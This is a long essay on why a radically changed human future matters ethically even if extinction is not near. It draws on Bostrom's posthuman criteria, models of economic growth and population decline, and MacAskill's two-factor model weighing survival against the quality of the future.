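# Why a radically different human future matters for ethics, even if extinction is not near

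## What the claim says

If humanity does not die out soon, its descendants may have ways of life, minds and values without precedent in human experience. Some philosophers and economists hold that this prospect alone makes it important to ask now which values should guide the future and what kinds of beings should inherit it. "Descendants" here means any beings that come from us, whether biological children, altered humans, copied minds or artificial minds that people make. "Values" are what a person or society cares about for its own sake and is guided by, which may differ from what is in fact good.

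The claim is partly factual and partly ethical. The factual part is that a surviving humanity could leave the human condition, meaning the range of lifespans, mental abilities, population sizes and ways of living that people have known so far. The ethical part is that futures outside that range differ greatly in worth, so it matters which values guide them and who lives in them. Neither part implies the other, since someone could expect radical change but think all the resulting worlds about equally good, or expect people to go on much as they are and still think a permanent dictatorship far worse than a free society.

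The claim is more modest than longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. It gives people a reason to think about a radically different human future, without ranking doing so against relieving poverty or preventing extinction.

### Early history

The idea took shape in Britain between the world wars. In *Daedalus; or, Science and the future*, a paper he read in 1923, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a student 150 years later describing a country where most embryos grow outside the body and breeders select the parents. He concluded that "no beliefs, no values, no institutions are safe" from science, and that there was hope only if mankind could adjust its morality to its powers. In his later story "The Last Judgment", descendants who have settled on Venus look back on the dead people of Earth with little regret. In a passage quoted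 by The Spectator (1927), they grant that the old race achieved individual happiness but object that "happiness does not summate". The crystallographer J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), imagined space colonies and mechanised bodies. He thought the outcome might be one or more new species, with the old mankind left on an Earth run as a zoo so well managed that its inhabitants never notice. He began the book by distinguishing the future people desire from the one fate will bring, and ended it by remarking that people were starting to see the future "as a function of our own action". Olaf Stapledon's novel of 1930 covered the longest period. Heller (2022), in *Last and First Men by Olaf Stapledon*, describes a history of some two billion years whose narrator belongs to the eighteenth human species.

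These writers were scientists and a novelist. The philosopher Jonathan Glover then examined the ethics of their subject at length in *What Sort of People Should There Be?* (1984), which covers genetic engineering, mood-changing drugs, machines that read thoughts, and lives spent in artificial dreams. Glover wrote that a decision to change human nature would be "a central moment in our history". In a later note, Glover called the book the first philosophical one on the ethics of genetic choices and wondered whether it had been too futuristic for its time.

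### What counts as radically different

Talk of radical change needs some threshold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, supplied one by calling a condition posthuman if it has at least one of these characteristics:

- a population greater than 1 trillion persons;
- a life expectancy greater than 500 years;
- a large share of people whose mental abilities exceed the highest now found in any human by more than two standard deviations;
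- near-complete control over what reaches the senses, for most people and most of the time;
- psychological suffering becoming rare among humans;
- any change of a magnitude or profundity comparable to one of these.

When Bostrom wrote, the world held about 6.6 billion people with an average life expectancy of 67 years. His thresholds are roughly 150 times that population and seven and a half times that lifespan. Meeting any one of his criteria is enough to make a condition posthuman. People who kept a 20-year-old's yearly risk of death would live about a thousand years on average, so their condition would be posthuman even if their minds and families were ordinary. Copying human minds onto computers would meet several criteria at once, since the copies need not age, could multiply in minutes or hours, and could live in virtual surroundings.

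Bostrom admits that the definition is vague and arbitrary. It does not require any change in human biology, because he is interested in a level of technological or economic development that transforms how people live, however that happens. It also leaves out values almost entirely. If a society kept our numbers, lifespans and abilities, but its members had stopped caring about truth or about one another, it would qualify only under the open-ended last item, if at all. Yet many people would think it stranger than a society of 500-year-olds. The word "posthuman" does not mean better either, and Bostrom warns readers of his charts that a higher level of technological development is not necessarily better.

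### Dying out and turning into something else

On Bostrom's account, the human species could end in two ways. It could die out with no meaningful replacement or continuation, or it could evolve or otherwise transform into one or more new forms of life, different enough that they no longer count as *Homo sapiens*. A biologist might record the loss of a species in both cases, but the moral difference is large, because humanity might have trillions of successors if it transforms and would have none if it dies out.

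"Human extinction" has several meanings. If "human" means *Homo sapiens*, extinction happens when that species disappears, even if successors replace it. If "human" also includes our successors (perhaps only those with a moral status comparable to ours), *Homo sapiens* could disappear without human extinction. A person who wants to preserve our species and a person who would gladly see a better one replace it can therefore both sincerely say they oppose human extinction. Critics of the second view use the narrow meaning and call it "pro-extinctionism". "Extinction" can also mean either going extinct, a process that may involve a great deal of death and suffering, or being extinct, the state that follows. Someone can deplore the process but see nothing bad in the state, because nobody would be there to suffer it.

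It is clearer to use "extinction" only when humanity dies out with no successors, and "transformation" when it has successors. This leaves open whether a given transformation would be good or bad.

Bostrom uses "existential catastrophe", or "existential disaster", for an event that either wipes out intelligent life from Earth or causes a "permanent and drastic curtailment of its potential for future desirable development". *Homo sapiens* could disappear without such a catastrophe if new forms of intelligent life were by then continuing and expanding on what we valued in the old humanity. Conversely, a sufficiently horrible global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if our species survived under it. Because the definition refers to "desirable" development, nobody can tell whether a transformation is a catastrophe without some view of what would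 have been worth having. The concept therefore already presupposes part of an answer to the question about values.

Two invented cases show why survival does not settle that question. Imagine two futures, each with ten billion people who live 600 years. Neither involves extinction, and both count as posthuman on lifespan alone. In one, people are healthy, suffering is rare, and citizens can argue with one another and replace institutions that turn out badly. In the other, a single regime controls what everyone sees and hears, uses the long lifespans to lengthen punishments, and can never fall. The two futures have the same number of people and the same number of years lived. They differ only in how the inhabitants live and what their rulers care about, yet almost anyone would call the difference enormous. The tyranny is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. If rebels could bring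 it down after a century and repair the damage, it would be terrible but not an existential catastrophe.

The example is easy to judge because the victims would agree with us. Glover points out that many possible worlds, such as the one in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, are bad by some of our values, yet their inhabitants would rate them highly. If the regime conditioned its subjects to love it, some observers would drop their objection, while others would think the case had become worse.

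### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind the claim runs as follows:

1. Humanity's survival is likely enough to be worth planning for.
2. If humanity survives, radical change in the human condition is possible or, on a stronger version, likely.
3. The outcomes of such change differ widely in worth.
4. Which outcome comes about depends in part on the values that guide the change and on the kinds of descendants who live through it.
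5. People now have some influence over those values and those kinds of descendants.

People now have a reason to ask which values should guide the future and who should inherit it, even if extinction is not near.

The premise about survival is the least disputed, because it requires so little. The estimates that Bostrom collected are grim. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30 per cent, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave it no better than even odds of surviving this century. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of existential disaster, with no time limit, below 25 per cent. He adds that scholars who think the threats severe may be more likely to write books about them. But even at face value, these figures leave survival a prospect worth planning for. Glover explicitly assumes survival in his book. He grants that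 avoiding disaster is the more urgent problem, but sees no reason why everyone should work on the most urgent one.

Moral disagreement arises over the premise that outcomes differ widely in worth. Some might hold that any thriving civilisation of descendants would be about as good as any other. Others might doubt that people now can rank worlds whose inhabitants would share few of today's values. Glover has some sympathy with this doubt, and is sceptical that philosophy can prove one set of values valid and the rest mistaken. He replies that there is "no total escape from our own viewpoint" when we decide what to do, and that giving weight to attitudes we do not share would itself express our values.

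One objection is that values do not steer the future, because social or technological forces far stronger than anybody's values determine what happens. Glover replies that it is hardly plausible that values have no impact at all, and that decisions to use or refuse genetic engineering would plainly alter who lives later. This seems right, but it answers only the extreme form of the objection. An opponent could concede that values have some impact and insist that competition for wealth and power outweighs it. Bostrom's view of technology leaves room for choice. He finds it plausible that continued research would eventually reach most important capabilities, whatever people fund first, but he notes that having a capability does not determine whether or how anyone will use it.

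The premise about present influence looks the most open to objection. Even if values decide the future, they might not be ours, since every later generation can revise what it inherits. Glover thinks present choices matter because people could drift by easy stages into a world that none of them would have chosen had they seen it whole from the start. Advocates of a new technique can offer a definite gain at each stage, such as less crime or higher average intelligence, while the objections stay vague. Or general revulsion could lead to a blanket ban, and later generations would lose things they would have valued greatly. He thinks waiting for better forecasts would not help, because people with a reputation for realism accept that a development is coming only when it is almost here. The atomic bomb exploded a decade after the physicist Ernest Rutherford had ruled out any practical use of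 atomic energy. This is a decent case for thinking early, but it does not show that the effects would last for thousands of years, and the conclusion is much more important if they would.

### A weak reading and a strong one

The argument has a weak reading, which needs only a real possibility of radical change, and a strong one, which needs such change to be likely. Bernal's position is borderline, since he called his scheme "more than a bare possibility" and gave it, or something like it, about an even chance. Glover needs only the weak reading. He pays limited attention to which developments are probable, because such predictions lose plausibility beyond a decade or so, and he deliberately picks extreme cases because they make conflicts between values sharp. Bostrom holds the strong reading, at least over long periods. He argues that the longer the time scale, the less likely it is that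 technological civilisation stays within the human condition throughout.

A rough calculation shows how much the probability of radical change matters. Let *s* be the chance that humanity survives, *r* the chance of radical change if it does, *d* the difference in worth between a good and a bad outcome of that change, and *i* the amount by which some effort now raises the chance of the good one. The expected gain from the effort is *s* × *r* × *i* × *d*. Raising *r* from 10 per cent to 90 per cent multiplies the gain by nine, which is a lot, but sensible people could disagree about *i* by a factor of a thousand, and *d* has no agreed unit. The weak reading can therefore support most of the argument, provided radical change is a serious possibility. If *r* were one in a billion, the argument would depend on a vast *d* making up for a minute chance, and many people distrust reasoning of that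 form.

The likelihood of radical change matters more to people who would prefer human life to stay as it is. They may hope to avoid a merely possible change by doing nothing. But if change is likely, doing nothing can still lead to a changed world, so even they have to decide what to protect and how.

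## Why a surviving humanity is unlikely to stay as it is

Bostrom's case that a surviving humanity will sooner or later leave the human condition works by elimination. He sorts the possible futures into four families:

- extinction;
- recurrent collapse, in which civilisation falls and recovers again and again without leaving the human condition;
- plateau, in which technology levels off at or somewhat above its present state and stays there;
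- posthumanity, in which at least one basic feature of human life changes radically.

If humanity survives, it can stay within the human condition for ever only by collapsing and recovering without end, or by settling on a plateau. If both become improbable over long periods, posthumanity is the only remaining outcome. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues later drew up a similar list in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (2019). They also concluded that civilisation was unlikely to stay broadly as it is into the distant future, partly because of slow astronomical changes.

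People may find a radically different future hard to picture because the human condition seems so old. Bostrom imagines that the Earth formed one year ago. On that scale, *Homo sapiens* appeared less than 12 minutes ago, farming began just over a minute ago, and the Industrial Revolution started less than two seconds ago. For most of human history, technology changed too slowly for anyone to notice. Bostrom quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner, who found no sign in the records of ancient dynasties that anybody expected the material conditions of life to change.

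### Endless collapse and recovery

Every recorded collapse has been local, and other societies carried on where the failed one left off. A worldwide collapse could be different, and it would count as an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever rebuild. But Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible case in which people survive but can never rebuild. More probably, the survivors' descendants would build another advanced civilisation, which would either last or collapse too.

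Civilisation could keep collapsing and recovering forever only if an unusual cause brought down every advanced society, even those that knew what ruined their predecessors and took precautions. That cause must also never be strong enough to kill everyone. Exhausted soil would not keep causing collapses, because some later society would presumably learn to farm more carefully. Engineered plagues might destroy one civilisation after another, but eventually one might leave no survivors.

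Simple probability makes the pattern look even less durable. Suppose each cycle of rise and fall carries a 5 per cent chance that humanity leaves the human range, either by dying out or by becoming posthuman. The chance of still being in that range is 95 per cent after one cycle, about 90 per cent after two, and about 0.6 per cent after 100. Any fixed chance above zero eventually has the same result, though a smaller one takes longer. Bostrom notes one exception, which is that the chance of leaving might shrink towards zero fast enough for humanity to have a lasting chance of staying in the range.

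| Chance of leaving in successive cycles | Still inside after 10 cycles | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 60% | 0.6% | practically none |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% |

If the chances of leaving humanity's present condition in successive periods are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, practically every possible history still leaves it eventually. If the chances shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the histories never do. Something like this faster decline could happen if every civilisation used up the most accessible ores and fuels. Each successor would then rise less high than the last and have less power to transform or destroy itself.

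The 5 per cent figure covers both extinction and posthumanity. Suppose four in five exits from the human condition are extinctions. After 100 cycles, just under 80 per cent of histories have ended in extinction, just under 20 per cent have become posthuman, and 0.6 per cent remain within the human range. About 97 per cent of the histories with survivors are therefore posthuman. This assumes that posthuman civilisations neither die out nor revert to a human condition, though Bostrom allows that some might revert.

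The calculation also assumes that leaving is possible. Someone who gives 20 per cent credence to an unbreakable barrier, and otherwise accepts the 5 per cent figure, should put the chance of staying inside for ever at 20 per cent, because the chance of staying shrinks towards zero over time only if there is no such barrier.

### Whether technology could level off for good

Technology could stop roughly where it is, or it could advance for a while and then level off short of a posthuman condition. Bostrom finds an immediate stop implausible because it would require humanity to have reached its final state during the fastest period of change in recorded history, and several long trends to end at once. He also lists techniques that look feasible, including controlling the chemistry of ageing and the brain circuits behind well-being. He suggests that anyone who doubts them should ask whether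 they doubt that such things are possible or only that they will come soon. It is much easier to believe that nobody will halt ageing within 50 years than that nobody will within 10,000.

The possibility that technological progress levels off later is harder to dismiss. He responds with the Technological Completion Conjecture, a bolder version of his view that continued research would reach most important capabilities. Under this conjecture, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological efforts do not effectively cease. He argues that even if people neglect one line of research, better instruments and theories from other fields will eventually make it so easy that a tiny effort succeeds.

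The conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of further effort would achieve it. Or people might never develop a technology that they could develop, even while research continues in other areas. For example, researchers might be able to perfect a way of redesigning the brain only through experiments on infants, which every society forbids. Someone could also accept the conjecture but expect research itself to stop. Bostrom does not insist that the conjecture is strictly true, and his argument does not require it to be. A posthuman condition requires only one radical change, so a few unattainable capabilities would not rule it out.

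Bostrom considers whether physical limits, difficulty or a decision to stop could hold technology back permanently. He doubts that physical limits would, because the known laws of nature appear to permit ways of life that meet his criteria and he sees no fundamental obstacle to creating them.

If people can manage each step toward a posthuman condition, technical difficulty will delay it but not prevent it. Difficulty would be a permanent barrier only if the necessary systems were so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or test them part by part. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safety devices in complex systems often backfire because they add new ways for things to go wrong. Limits of this kind may well block some technologies, but to cause a plateau they would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and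 every other sufficient route, which Bostrom thinks unlikely. He is also unpersuaded that a limit on social complexity would prevent a posthuman condition, since that condition may not require much more social complexity than already exists.

That leaves a decision to stop, whether people make it deliberately or drift into institutions that have the same effect. Bostrom sets out four problems that a worldwide halt would have to solve:

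1. Enough people must become unwilling to continue, against what now looks like an inexorable process of invention.
2. The halt must cover the whole world, leaving no country and no underground movement able to carry on.
3. It must survive for tens of thousands of years and more without anyone overturning it.
4. Whatever brings it about and keeps it in place must not itself create a posthuman condition, as worldwide mind control might.

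Permanence is an especially demanding requirement. If each century brings a 1 per cent chance that the halt breaks down, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 100,000. Bostrom concedes that a plateau might outlast a cycle of collapses, because a very stable regime with extensive surveillance could choose to keep things as they are. But a regime able to do that for 100,000 years would probably have to shape what its subjects see and want so thoroughly that their condition counted as posthuman. This is a fair point about the means a halt would need, but it depends partly on the open-ended last item in his definition of posthuman. A critic could complain that this lets him count any sufficiently durable halt as support for his thesis.

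Humanity might instead continue its research but decline to use some of the results. Most people might refuse very long lives, for instance. If one child in ten could expect to live 1,000 years and the rest 80, average life expectancy would be 172 years, far below the 500 that Bostrom requires. Yet with a steady flow of births, the long-lived would eventually make up 58 per cent of everyone alive, because each would live much longer. A refusal would therefore keep the world as it is only if nearly everyone joined it.

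### What the growth figures prove

Economic history gives a separate reason to think things won't stay as they are. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output took after the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, with the last ending in 1975. Doublings then stopped getting shorter. The next took 20 years, and the one after that had already taken more than 20 when he wrote.

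In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) fitted a model to estimates of output going back two million years. Output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and about every 909 years under farming, and under industry the doubling time is approaching about six years. If a new mode of growth brought a similar speedup, output would double in roughly two weeks. A handful of transitions is little evidence for so large a projection. The same reasoning dated the next transition to 1976 or 1996, and both years had passed by the time Hanson revised the paper in 2000.

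The older figures are also shaky. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found that a well-known set of estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He thinks the Industrial Revolution could just as well have been a one-off jump as a stage in a long acceleration. A commenter replied that growth since 1500, where the data are better, fits continuous acceleration more closely than a series of jumps. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether forecasters should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent slowdown.

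In *This Can't Go On* (2021), the writer Holden Karnofsky makes a calculation that doesn't depend on this history. He supposes only that output keeps growing by 2 per cent a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. After 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time without travelling far faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

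Some readers objected that output measures value rather than matter, so creativity could keep raising it without using more atoms. Karnofsky replies in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* with absurdly generous assumptions. He supposes that the best single second of someone's life is worth as much as the whole world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person enjoying a full year of such seconds. At 2 per cent growth, output would reach even that total in about 9,150 years. (He counts roughly ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this moves the date by little more than a century.) He doesn't rule out continued growth, but he thinks it would require people to re-engineer human experience at a fundamental level.

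Present growth is therefore temporary, unless human life changes beyond recognition. But it does not follow that the next stage is posthuman. Karnofsky lists stagnation and collapse as possibilities, as well as explosive growth. Growth might fade out once average incomes reached ten times today's, with ten billion people still living to about 90. Wealth is also not among Bostrom's criteria for a posthuman condition. He calculated that on past trends the world of 2100 would be almost 50 times richer than the world of 2007, but that wealth alone would only make the human condition a very rich one. The growth figures rule out the familiar future in which everything keeps improving by a few per cent a year, but the argument about plateaus is still needed to show that a posthuman future is likely.

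### Fewer people and harder discoveries

When Bostrom wrote, forecasters expected just over nine billion people by 2050, and he gives little thought to a long decline afterwards. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, think such a decline is likely. The world's average birth rate has fallen from about 5 children per woman in 1950 to a little above 2, and two-thirds of people live in countries where it is below the replacement level. Where the average number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen low, it has not recovered.

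As Geruso and Spears point out, the population keeps shrinking as long as the birth rate stays below two children per two adults. At 1.6 children, each generation is a fifth smaller than the one before. Eight billion people would become fewer than one billion after ten generations and fewer than two individuals after a hundred, or about 3,000 years. Depopulation must therefore end in recovery, extinction, or some new way of bringing people into being. Spears and Geruso add in an earlier chapter (2023, *With a Whimper*) that small populations are more exposed to extinction, because a threat that a large population could withstand might wipe out a small one.

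Recovery is possible, and *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) models scenarios with and without a rebound. *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) disputes the view that a rebound must come because children from large families tend to have large families themselves, and so such families should eventually dominate. That inference can fail if high-fertility groups don't keep enough of their children in their way of life. A group that averages three children per couple but keeps only 60 per cent of them shrinks by a tenth each generation, while a group averaging seven would grow unless it lost more than about 70 per cent.

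A shrinking population could also stall technology before anyone became posthuman. In the simplest model in *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022), people discover ideas, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. If income per person now grows at rate *g* and the population shrinks at rate *η*, income per person approaches a ceiling of exp(*g*/*η*) times its present level. With both rates at 1 per cent, the ceiling is about 2.7 times today's income. If the population shrinks half as fast, it is about 7.4 times. If ideas also become harder to find, at the pace that case studies of research suggest, the ceiling of 2.7 drops to between 1.6 and 1.9.

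Population decline seems the most realistic route to a standstill, because nobody has to choose or enforce it. But the standstill lasts only while the population keeps falling, so it ends in extinction if nothing interrupts it. If the population settled at a lower level, discovery would continue. The model also assumes that humans make the discoveries. AI Impacts notes that biological limits like this one might change if machines could replace human labour, and minds copied onto computers would have the same effect.

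Jones observes that even as ideas get harder to find, a population of constant size keeps finding new ones, so living standards rise without limit, though more and more slowly. In his equations, income after *t* years is (1 + *βgt*)^(1/*β*) times its starting level, where *g* is the initial annual growth rate and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *g* is 1 per cent and *β* is 3, one of the values he uses, income doubles in about 230 years, but takes about 33,000 years to grow tenfold and about 33 million to grow a hundredfold.

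This is awkward for Bostrom, who says that a long series of feasible steps is no barrier "given enough time". Thirty-three million years is more than 150 times as long as our species has existed, and many things could kill everyone in that time. But income is only a rough guide to capability. Ending ageing might need a hundredfold rise in income or hardly any rise at all, and nobody knows which. Bostrom accepts a related point about intelligence. Smarter minds may speed up research into increasing intelligence further, but people will make the easiest improvements first, so runaway progress requires intelligence to grow faster than the difficulty of each further step.

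### Love, rivalry and loss

Another objection is that all this technology could arrive without changing what matters. People will still fall in love, compete for status and grieve for their dead, just as they did before farming. Bostrom accepts that some aspects of the human condition may never change, and he sees no conflict between his view and Francis Fukuyama's thesis that liberal democracy is the final form of government. Feelings like love and envy have also lasted through large changes before. There are now at least a thousand times as many people as there were before farming, and they live perhaps three times as long as their Pleistocene ancestors.

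Still, the same feelings can play out differently in a different kind of life. Suppose two partners each kept a 20-year-old's yearly risk of death, about one in a thousand. They could expect some 500 years together before one of them died. Someone with 50 friends in the same position would lose one about every 20 years, and never to old age. These people would still love and mourn, but marriage, inheritance and funerals as we know them developed around much shorter lives. We might find some parts of their lives easy to understand and others very strange.

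The feelings themselves might also not last. Bostrom foresees drugs and other techniques for adjusting emotional character and romantic attachments. If people could switch off jealousy, or end grief after a month, these feelings would last only where people chose to keep them. The objection would then depend on a prediction about what our descendants will want. That prediction may be correct, but it could no longer rest on a human nature that nobody can alter.

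### Whether and when

None of these arguments shows when change will come. Bostrom compares the future to a journey on which a traveller's position may be hard to predict after one hour but easy to predict after five. So a failed forecast of early change is weak evidence against eventual change. The statistician I. J. Good thought in 1965 that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but that tells us little about the next thousand years. Equally, good reasons to expect change within 10,000 years are not reasons to expect it within a lifetime. Some readers of the calculation about atoms told its author, in effect, to call them in a few thousand years. Karnofsky replies in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that he tries to see things as an observer billions of years old would, for whom the present rate of growth has only just begun.

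The current dispute over pace is mostly about AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan report that many heads of AI companies expect it to compress a century of progress into a few years. They disagree. They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations can change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. People who expect very rapid change think a superintelligent machine would overcome such obstacles. Karnofsky takes seriously an economy that doubles every year or every month. Given the limits set by the number of atoms, yearly doubling could last at most about 250 years, and monthly doubling about 20. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect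 the transformative effects to take decades. They add that they are not predicting an end to progress at that point, and that they do not know what comes after it.

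## The view that the quality of the future matters as much as survival

If humanity can survive and still end up with almost any kind of future, survival is only part of making the future go well. In August 2025 the research organisation Forethought published "Better Futures", a series of essays on the quality of the future if humanity survives. The philosopher William MacAskill led the series. Fin Moorhouse wrote two of the essays with him, and Phil Trammell co-wrote a supplement.

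MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, distinguishes two ways of improving the long-term future. Surviving means making humanity more likely to avoid a near-term catastrophe such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. Flourishing means improving the future that follows if humanity does avoid one. People working to improve the far future have mostly focused on survival, but he thinks flourishing deserves about the same priority. He does not assume that people must always bring about the best outcome, whatever the means. Someone who thinks it wrong to sacrifice people now for a better future can still want to know which future is better.

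### The two-factor model

The model estimates the expected value of the future, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability, as *S* × *F*. *S* is the chance of getting through this century without an event that fixes the value of the future near zero. *F* is the expected value of the future if humanity survives. Extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1. *Supplement*, MacAskill's 2026 essay with Trammell, defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Survival in this sense requires more than avoiding extinction, so humanity would not have survived if worthless machines took all power forever but left people alive.

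In MacAskill's illustration, *S* is 80 per cent and *F* is 10 per cent, which he says is close to his own view. The future is then worth 8 per cent of the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would raise this only to 10 per cent, because the future would still be only a tenth as good as it could be. Raising *F* from 10 to 12.5 per cent without reducing the threats would have the same effect. Raising *F* to 100 per cent would bring the total to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 percentage points, which is 36 times the 2 points gained by removing every threat.

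The ratio of the two possible gains is *S*(1 − *F*) / *F*(1 − *S*), which is above 1 whenever *S* is larger than *F*. The table keeps *S* at 80 per cent and varies *F*.

| *F* | Value of the future now | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfecting *F* | Ratio | *F* that would match removing all risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.2 points | 79.2 points | 396 | 1.25% |
| 10% | 8% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 | 12.5% |
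| 50% | 40% | 10 points | 40 points | 4 | 62.5% |
| 70% | 56% | 14 points | 24 points | 1.7 | 87.5% |
| 90% | 72% | 18 points | 8 points | 0.4 | none |

If *F* is already 70 per cent, flourishing is still the larger problem, but only just. *F* would then have to rise by 17.5 points, instead of 2.5, to match the benefit of removing all risk. If *F* is 90 per cent, no improvement in quality could match that benefit.

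The result depends much less on the odds of survival. With *F* at 10 per cent, flourishing remains the larger problem unless the chance of catastrophe is above 90 per cent. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill 2025), MacAskill cited estimates of the risk this century ranging from 1 per cent (superforecasters, on extinction) to 16 per cent (the philosopher Toby Ord, on all existential catastrophes). A commenter, Seth Herd, replied that nobody who studies the risk from AI closely can put it below 10 per cent. He may be right, but a risk somewhat above 10 per cent would not change the result.

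These ratios compare solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. The 36-fold advantage appears only if equal effort closes an equal share of the gap between each factor and its ceiling. Closing 1 per cent of the gap adds 0.9 points to *F* but only 0.2 points to *S*. If equal effort instead added one point to either factor, the advantage would be eightfold. If it raised either factor by the same proportion, there would be no advantage, because the two factors are multiplied together. MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare shares of the gap, but which comparison is right depends on what effort achieves, so the argument from scale also depends on how tractable each problem is.

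### Whether rescued worlds are worse than average

Multiplying the factors treats them as independent, and they may not be. A world that only just escapes catastrophe is probably badly run in other ways too. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. The averages are again 10 per cent for *F* and 20 per cent for the risk. But the badly run world accounts for 95 per cent of the risk, so a future saved from catastrophe is on average worth only 1.9 per cent of the best. Removing all the risk would then add 0.38 points to the value of the future, rather than the 2 points given by multiplying the averages.

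A commenter called Larks doubted the direction of the link. Competition between companies and countries makes catastrophe more likely, but it has also produced much of human progress, and a single world power might lower the risk of catastrophe while making the future worse. MacAskill accepted that competition had driven progress in the past, but thought this a poor guide to a time when scientific and economic progress no longer distinguishes some societies from others. If Larks is right, rescued worlds could be better than average, and the adjustment would favour survival. Nobody has evidence that settles this, and the figures in the example are invented.

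Another commenter, JackM, objected that surviving one century is not enough, since humanity would lose most of its future anyway if it remained in danger. MacAskill answered that later dangers reduce the value of both kinds of work by the same proportion. If humanity had only an even chance of lasting after 2100, both gains would halve and the ratio between them would still be 36. He added that lowering risk permanently, for instance by making human decisions wiser, looks more like work on flourishing. A third commenter, Arepo, offered settling other planets as a counterexample, because many independent settlements would make extinction much less likely without making anyone wiser.

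MacAskill and Trammell also suggest that human extinction might be a smaller loss than people suppose. They think that if only humans died out, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation on Earth eventually. This is a reason to think the loss smaller only for those who would value such a civilisation about as much as one that came from us.

### Wrongs that nobody notices

The case depends on *F* being low. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that *F* is low unless later people deliberately aim for the best futures and find them, because only a narrow range of possible futures is that good.

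Part of their evidence is that, since the beginning of farming, most people have lived in societies that kept slaves, subjugated women, punished prisoners brutally or fixed a person's rank at birth. People believed in these practices and were not forced into them by scarcity. Often even the victims did not see that the practices were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this an ongoing moral catastrophe. They take the phrase from the philosopher Evan Williams, but use it to mean a very large loss of value, whether or not many people are to blame.

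*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), the collected text of the series, gives the present as another example. Farming makes tens of billions of animals live in misery every year, and this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. The text also describes what other moral outlooks would condemn. Cosmopolitans would object that millions of children die of easily preventable diseases, and opponents of abortion would object to the more than 70 million abortions a year, over 100 times the number of homicides. Environmentalists would object to the loss of species and socialists to extreme inequality, while most religions hold that most people follow the wrong faith or none.

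This list is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the outlooks contradict one another, so any possible world would look like a catastrophe to someone. The history is better evidence, because it shows that a society can't rely much on its confidence in its own decency. Wealth and peace do not obviously make that confidence more reliable.

They describe a "common-sense utopia" to show how a pleasant future could go wrong. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. Yet people might own those artificial minds, and owning a being with moral status may be wrong even if it enjoys its work. Giving these minds the vote might be unsafe, because they could multiply until they outvoted everyone else. That would be a disaster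 if there is something distinctively important about human values.

People could also be mistaken about what makes a life go well. At present this makes little practical difference, because health, money and education help whether wellbeing consists of pleasant experience, getting what one wants, or goods such as knowledge and friendship. A civilisation that can design minds would have to choose between these theories. It might fill the future with beings in constant bliss who know nothing and love nobody. That future would be excellent if pleasant experience is all that matters, but otherwise it would lack almost everything of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the worth of a future as roughly the product of many such factors, so a single serious mistake could remove most of its value.

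In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (2026), the writer Bentham's Bulldog, who now works for Forethought, argues by induction that because no society has ever been close to the best possible, nobody should expect a future one to be unless something specific pushes it there. But a good outcome could be near despite a bad record. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone whose life is satisfying except for chronic pain. If doctors find a cure, a life that was far from ideal can become almost ideal at once. Material abundance might similarly correct some of the world's present wrongs, particularly those that come from poverty. It seems less likely to correct wrongs that people commit because they think them right.

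### What a tenth of the best means

The percentages used to compare futures come from gambles. One future is defined as twice as good as another if an even chance of the better one, with extinction otherwise, is exactly as good as having the other for certain. Describing a happy world as worth 10 per cent of the best can still sound like calling it nearly worthless, and some readers would probably prefer a scale that started from the present.

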